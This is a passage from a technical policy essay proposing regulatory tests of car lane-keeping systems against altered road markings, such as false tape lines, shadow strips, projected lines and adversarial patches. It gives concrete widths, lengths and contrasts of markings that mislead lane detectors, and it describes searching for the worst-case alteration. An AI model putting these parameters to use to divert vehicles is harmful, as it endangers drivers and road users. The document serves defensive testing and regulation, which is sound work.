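The model also needs a limit on how conspicuous an alteration may be. A panel of drivers could watch videos of the approach to the road with and without the alteration. The comparison is needed because people also notice oddities on ordinary roads, as some participants in the shadow study did. An alteration would be within the limit if the share of drivers who would take over is at most 25 percentage points higher than on the unaltered road. The limit should not apply to automated driving, since nobody may be watching.

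Manufacturers can object that nobody has documented such an attack outside research. They can also object that altering a road is already illegal, but this is a weak argument, because hacking into a car is illegal too and UN Regulation No 155 still requires manufacturers to defend against it. The shadow researchers claim that their method falls into a legal grey zone because it leaves the road surface untouched. They probably overstate this, since many countries punish anyone who deliberately endangers traffic, whatever the means.

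Rarity is a better argument for limiting track tests. An authority could hardly justify weeks of track time for something nobody has recorded. It can justify track tests with false lines, because drivers already meet similar lines left after roadworks. Dirt-like patches have no everyday counterpart, so most testing of them should take place in simulation, where it costs little.

### Which alterations count

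The specification needs families of alteration whose parameters a technical service can set and measure on the ground. Jing and colleagues described their markings by physical quantities because lens distortion makes it hard to turn a pattern of pixels into a marking on a road. The same choice makes sense here:

| Family | What the tester varies | Starting range |
|---|---|---|
| False line of tape or paint | Length, width, sideways offset, contrast, one line or a pair | 20 to 100 m long, 6 to 36 cm wide |
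| Dark strip | Length, width, offset, contrast | Same sizes, darker than the road |
| Dirt-like patch | Size and strength of the pattern | Grey tones darker than the real lines, which stay visible |
| Projected line | As for a false line, plus the moment it appears | In darkness, switched on before or during the approach |
| Shaped sunlight | Length, width, angle, offset, brightness | Over 10 m long, 6 to 36 cm wide, under 15° to the real line |

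The width range comes from the shadow study, in which strips of these widths consistently misled all three detectors if they were also long enough and at a shallow angle. The dark strip is based on earlier research, cited in the same study, on black lines painted to divert a self-driving system.

The shadow study also shows which properties testers need to vary in fine steps. It started with a strip 12 centimetres wide and 30 metres long that misled all three detectors, then varied one property at a time at six levels of brightness. Strips 8 or 12 centimetres wide often failed to mislead the detectors when contrast was low, while those 15 or 20 centimetres wide still worked. Strips 10 or 20 metres long lost effect at the lowest contrasts, and strips 30 or 40 metres long worked in most daylight. Offset and angle mattered much less within the range tested. A specification could therefore use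 many values for length, width and contrast and only a few for offset and angle.

Zhang and colleagues' method for ranking natural illusions offers a way to revise the list of families. They used three sources: American and British crash databases that record causes such as shadows and glare, the frequency of each illusion in large collections of driving images, and failures in OpenPilot's logs. Crash databases have no entry for altered markings, so a ranking of those would have to rely on the other two sources and new research.

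### One scenario, worked through

In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) propose describing scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, so that experts can discuss it. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range. A concrete scenario, the only kind that someone can drive, gives each parameter a single value.

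A functional scenario for a false line might be: on a straight road with a clear line on each side, a car with lane centring switched on approaches a false line that branches off the right-hand line towards the verge, as the edge of a slip road would. The other two levels look like this:

| Parameter | Range in the logical scenario | Value in one concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 60 to 130 km/h | 100 km/h |
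| Length of the false line | 20 to 100 m | 60 m |
| Distance from the true line at the far end | 0.5 to 3.5 m | 2.1 m |
| Width of the false line | 6 to 36 cm | 15 cm |
| Contrast of the false line with the road | 1.2:1 to 5:1 | 3:1 |
| Contrast of the true lines with the road | 2:1 to 5:1 | 4:1 |

The lane is 3.5 metres wide, the car is 1.8 metres wide and starts in the middle, and the road is dry and in daylight. The angle of the false line is not given a separate range because it follows from the line's length and the distance at the far end. A separate range would allow contradictory values, such as a 100-metre line at 15 degrees, which would end 26 metres off the road. Menzel and colleagues require scenarios to be free of such inconsistencies.

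Suppose the software mistakes the false line for the right-hand edge of the lane and steers for the midpoint between the edges:

1. At 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s, the car passes the 60-metre line in 2.16 seconds.
2. Over that distance, the supposed edge moves 2.1 metres to the right, so the midpoint moves 1.05 metres.
3. The car has 0.85 metres on each side. If it follows the midpoint exactly, its right side ends up 0.2 metres over the true line.
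4. It reaches the true line when the false one is 1.7 metres away, which is 48.6 metres along and 1.75 seconds after the false line begins.

This example doesn't require sharp steering. The midpoint moves sideways at about 0.5 m/s, which is the faster of the two drift speeds in the approval test for emergency lane keeping.

According to *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020), a scenario becomes a test case once it has pass and fail criteria. Some lane-keeping research uses a simpler definition. In *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a test case is a list of points that a simulator joins into a road. Such a list can vary the road's bends but cannot describe a false line.

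Regulators could test a selection of the possible alterations, as they already do with the speeds and distances in cut-in tests. They could not test every alteration, because a continuous range contains unlimited values. Even five values for each of the six parameters would give 5⁶ = 15,625 concrete scenarios, which would take 781 hours at three minutes each.

With six parameters of five values each, 25 suitably chosen runs can include every pair of values from any two parameters at least once. These runs would reveal a weakness that depends on two parameters, such as a wide false line beside a faint true one, but could miss one that depends on three. Menzel and colleagues say that an earlier proposal, which combined such methods with tests at the edges of each range, lacked a way to determine meaningful coverage. The published methods therefore help a tester spread runs sensibly, but give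 an authority no way to judge how many are enough.

### Fixed references

Laboratories can compare cars only if they all test with the same markings, so the specification needs a small set of reference alterations. Six might be enough: the false line in the example, its mirror image, a pair of parallel false lines, a dark strip, a dirt-like patch printed from a published file and a projected line. The pair matters because in the shadow study's simulations OpenPilot left its lane only when two strips formed the edges of a false lane.

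UNECE Regulation No 171 already refers to standard dummies for pedestrians, bicycles and vehicles, and the approval documents must record the details needed to reproduce them. A reference marking would need to be specified in the same way, including its size, colour, contrast by day and reflectivity at night.

Sunlight is a poor reference because its angle changes by the hour. A canopy projecting 5 metres from the top of a 10-metre building casts a shadow that reaches about 15 metres from the wall when the sun is at 45 degrees, but 62 metres when it is at 10 degrees. Laboratories could instead lay removable film with the same outline and contrast as a sunlit strip.

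Publishing the references encourages manufacturers to train their software on the test. Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest how this could happen, although they were measuring something else. They further trained detectors that had been trained on real roads, using clean images from their simulator. F1, the score that combines missed and false lines, rose by 9 to 15 points on the simulator's test images but fell by 0.5 to 1.4 points on real ones.

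Training a car to ignore every false line in the published ranges, while still following genuine ones, would make it safer. Training does harm when the car learns only the six references. The authority should therefore use the references for comparison and base its verdict on alterations that the manufacturer has not seen. It would draw these from the published ranges and add those that a search on the particular car finds.

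### Searching for the worst case

An attacker would look for the alteration that works best on one car model, so the technical service has to do the same. In a simulator that runs the production software, a search program generates an alteration, records the car's lateral deviation as it drives over it, and uses the results to generate better alterations. Jing and colleagues and the shadow researchers used methods that need only these results, so the technical service wouldn't need access to the software's internals. A search with 50 candidates over 40 rounds requires 2,000 simulated drives, or about 11 hours at 20 seconds each.

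Calculating the patches requires access to the neural network. The manufacturer could do this on its own premises while the technical service supervises, just as authorities already inspect confidential safety documents there.

A pattern may work only because of a quirk of the simulator and fail on a real road. To reduce this risk, Sato and colleagues added small random errors to the car's simulated movement and blurred the patch during their search, so that the final pattern would still work despite inaccuracies. The specification should require both steps.

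A weak search for harmful alterations makes a vulnerable car look safe. Hamon and Junklewitz found that even a published attack is hard to reproduce, and one detector that seemed robust failed on lines designed to fool another. Before testing the car, the laboratory should run its search on an old version of OpenPilot with a known weakness, and count the search only if it finds that weakness. It should also test the car with the worst alterations it has found for other cars. Even then, a search that finds nothing shows only that this amount of effort was not enough to find a weakness.

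### How many runs?

Statistics can say how much a series of successful runs proves. Suppose a car fails on a share p of the alterations in a family, and the tester draws n of them at random. The chance that the car passes every run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, the tester needs this chance to be no more than 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

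Here ln is the natural logarithm. For p = 5 per cent, n = −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, which means 59 runs. If the tester decides in advance to tolerate one failure, the number rises:

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failure | Runs needed with one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

Two successful runs are enough for a base test under Regulation No 171, but by the same formula they rule out only failure rates above 78 per cent.

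The calculation assumes that the tester samples a new alteration for every run. Fifty-nine drives over the same strip of tape in the same light provide little more evidence than one drive.

These figures apply when combinations of markings arise at random, as they roughly do with worn paint and forgotten roadwork lines, but an attacker chooses them deliberately. A car that fails on 1 per cent of the 15,625 combinations in the example, or about 156 of them, has a 55 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁹) of passing 59 random runs. If it fails on only 0.1 per cent, or about 16 combinations, it has a 74 per cent chance of passing 299 runs. An attacker needs just one of those 16, and a search program that improves its proposals step by step may find it in an evening.

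Random sampling is almost useless for finding dirt-like patches that divert a car. If one pattern in a billion did so, a tester would need about three billion random patterns to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Sato and colleagues found such patterns by repeatedly calculating how to improve the previous one.

The technical service should therefore report two results separately, because averaging them would hide both. The share of random alterations on which the car failed helps estimate everyday risk. The largest lateral deviation the search found, together with the number of simulated drives needed to find it, is better evidence of what an attacker could do.

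### From simulation to the track

Most of the drives have to take place in simulation, which is useful only if it predicts what the real car does. In Regulation No 171, UNECE recommends that manufacturers compare simulated and physical results, document the uncertainty and add safety margins where it is large. If the results don't match well enough, the assessor may ask the manufacturer to repeat either kind of test. But each manufacturer proposes and justifies its own tolerance, so tolerances could vary widely.

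A fixed tolerance for the difference between simulation and track results would be better. For example, the technical service could run 20 concrete scenarios in simulation and on the track, including 10 with altered markings and some that the car fails. The simulation would be acceptable if the largest lateral deviation differed from the track result by no more than 0.1 metres on average and the pass/fail verdict matched in at least 18 of the 20 scenarios. Comparing results on clean lines alone would not be enough, because a simulator that predicts the car's behaviour on clean lines may still be wrong about markings altered with tape.

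The choice of measure matters as much as the tolerance. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt four simulated routes on a model road, and a detector's accuracy was 71.1 per cent in simulation and 69.6 per cent on the model. When 100 people rated how natural the images looked on a scale of 1 to 5, the simulated ones scored 3.89 and the real ones 3.98. Both results are encouraging, but neither shows that a car would steer the same way. Detectors trained only on the simulated images had F1 scores 5 to 7 points lower on real roads than those trained on real images, even though people rated the two sets almost equally natural.

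The next stage adds real hardware. In a 2026 study cited in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, da Silva and colleagues connected a real camera and a lane-detection program to a detailed vehicle model in simulated rain and fog. Another option is vehicle-in-the-loop testing, UNECE's term for tests in which a real car moves on a track or test bed while software supplies part of its surroundings. The technical service could insert a false line into the camera images while the car drives on an empty track. It could try many alterations this way without laying tape, but this would not check how real tape appears in camera images.

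In the model-car study, each run lasts 13 seconds and the projector switches on after five. This timing would be useful in a test because the first five seconds of each run show how the car drives without the alteration, providing a baseline.

The final stage, on a closed track, might consist of 97 runs: one over each of 59 random alterations, two over each of the ten worst alterations the search found, and three over each of the six references. At 20 minutes each, including laying the tape, the runs would take about 32 hours, or four working days. The false lines should lead the car towards a wide, empty run-off area. A test driver should be ready to brake but, as in the existing tests, should not correct the steering.

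### What counts as a pass

The basic measure is lateral deviation, which Sato and Chen proposed measuring from the lane centre and which a laboratory can record with positioning equipment. The limit should depend on the true line, because the 0.735-metre threshold from the patch studies fits a vehicle 2.13 metres wide in a 3.6-metre lane, and a narrower car would still be inside its lane at that deviation. The rule in Regulation No 171 that the car must not unintentionally cross a lane marking works for any width.

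Manufacturers of driver assistance will reply that the driver is responsible. Legally this is correct, but Regulation No 171 also requires the system to remain controllable. The test can check whether the driver has a realistic chance. Suppose the car drifts towards the line at a steady speed v without a warning, and the driver reacts after r seconds by steering back at a deceleration a. The car stays in its lane if

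v × r + v² / (2a) ≤ g

where g is the gap between car and line. With r = 2.5 seconds, a = 3 m/s² and g = 0.85 metres, v can be at most 0.33 m/s. The false line in the example makes the car drift at 0.5 m/s, too fast for an average driver to prevent the crossing. Many drivers are slower than average, so an authority could reasonably set a lower limit.

The verdicts could then be:

| What the car does | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
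|---|---|---|
| Stays in the true lane and keeps steering | Pass | Pass |
| Warns the driver, stays in the lane and hands over | Pass with at least 2.5 seconds' warning | Pass with at least 10 seconds' warning |
| Crosses the line without a warning, at 0.33 m/s or less | Pass only if the authority accepts the manufacturer's justification | Fail |
| Crosses the line faster than that | Fail | Fail |
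| Brakes at 2.5 m/s² or more for no valid reason, or stops in the lane | Fail | Fail |

In the third row, the manufacturer would have to show that false lines lie outside the declared system boundaries and explain why the system remains safe even though it cannot detect them. The braking limit comes from the American steel-plate test. The last row is necessary because a car that stops in the middle of its lane would pass a test that measured only lateral deviation.

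The system must also withdraw assistance safely. Regulation No 171 forbids a sudden loss of steering support and requires strategies to prevent rapid switching between active and stand-by modes. A false line could easily cause such switching if the software accepts it in one image and rejects it in the next, so the test should count how often the system changes mode during a run.

A car could also pass by never following an unusual line, but it would then be dangerous at roadworks. The specification therefore needs runs in which the diverging line is genuine, such as a temporary line with the old one properly removed, and the car must follow it. It also needs runs on the unaltered road, where the system must stay active.

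For the result sheet, the standard on faults, ISO 26262, supplies most of the fields. According to Menzel and colleagues, it requires each test case to state an identification, the item being checked, the configuration, the environment, the input over time and the expected behaviour. With invented measurements, a sheet for the example might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identification | False line on straight road, scenario 17, run 1 |
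| Requirement | The car must not unintentionally cross a lane marking |
| Vehicle and settings | Software identification number; lane centring on; hands off the wheel |
| Environment | Dry asphalt, daylight, sun behind the car |
| Input over time | 0 s: car centred at 100 km/h; 5.0 s: false line begins; 7.2 s: false line ends |
| Expected behaviour | The right front tyre stays inside the true line |
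| Measured behaviour | Crossed the line at 6.9 s; largest deviation 1.0 m; drift 0.5 m/s; no warning; no braking |
| Verdict | Fail |

The technical service should keep the software's record of the lane with the test sheet. The record would show whether the detector identified the false line as the true one or the planner failed, so the manufacturer would know which to repair.

### After a software update

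A test result applies only to the software that the technical service tested, since further training can make a lane detector easier to mislead. Regulation No 171 provides for an identification number for software relevant to approval. The test specification should state that retraining the lane detector is always relevant to approval, even if the manufacturer calls the update a minor improvement.

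Repeating four days on the track for every update would be excessive. The manufacturer could instead rerun the references, the old worst cases and a new search in simulation, which takes about a night of computing. The new search is necessary because retraining may remove an old weakness and create another. The car would need to return to the track only if the largest deviation had grown by more than 0.1 metres or if the car failed a scenario it had passed before.

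### Should the test be compulsory?

One argument against a compulsory test is that road authorities are responsible for keeping markings correct. Good maintenance reduces the number of cars that meet a false line, but a test would help limit the consequences for those that do. Road authorities can remove a strip of tape quickly once they know about it, but on a road with 10,000 vehicles a day, about 2,500 would pass a false line in six hours. Inspectors may also overlook a patch that looks like a repair, and they would find nothing the morning after someone projected a line at night.

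A more serious problem is that the search produces working instructions for diverting a car that is about to go on sale. The authority and the manufacturer would have to keep the worst cases secret, at least until an update had fixed them. The published regulation could still include the families, the ranges and the pass criteria. The drawback is that outsiders could not check the most important part of the result while the worst cases were secret.

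Other sectors have accepted this drawback. The EU's 2014 regulation on tachographs, which record truck drivers' hours, requires a recording unit to have a security certificate before it can get type approval. The laboratory that evaluates the device tries to defeat its protection and grades each attack by the time, expertise, product knowledge, access and equipment it requires. The threat model for altered roads could use the same scale. In the United States, the government certifies airport baggage scanners in tests with real explosives. Manufacturers know the task, but the government keeps the exact types and amounts of explosive secret.

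These examples show that a public procedure can work when the test items are secret, and that European authorities already require an attack on one part of a truck before approval. They are weaker evidence that altered markings need the same treatment. Haulage companies have a financial motive to falsify driving hours, and terrorists have repeatedly attacked aircraft, but there is no comparable record for lane markings.

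The case for a compulsory test is therefore strongest for plain false lines. They cost little to lay, and the same test runs cover marking mistakes left after roadworks. A compulsory minimum would also stop manufacturers from avoiding the test by applying for approval in a country that doesn't require it. A reasonable first step would be to require the search for worst cases in simulation and have the authority check a few of them on the track. Calculated patches could remain part of the safety audit until someone shows, with a real patch and a moving car, that they work on production vehicles.
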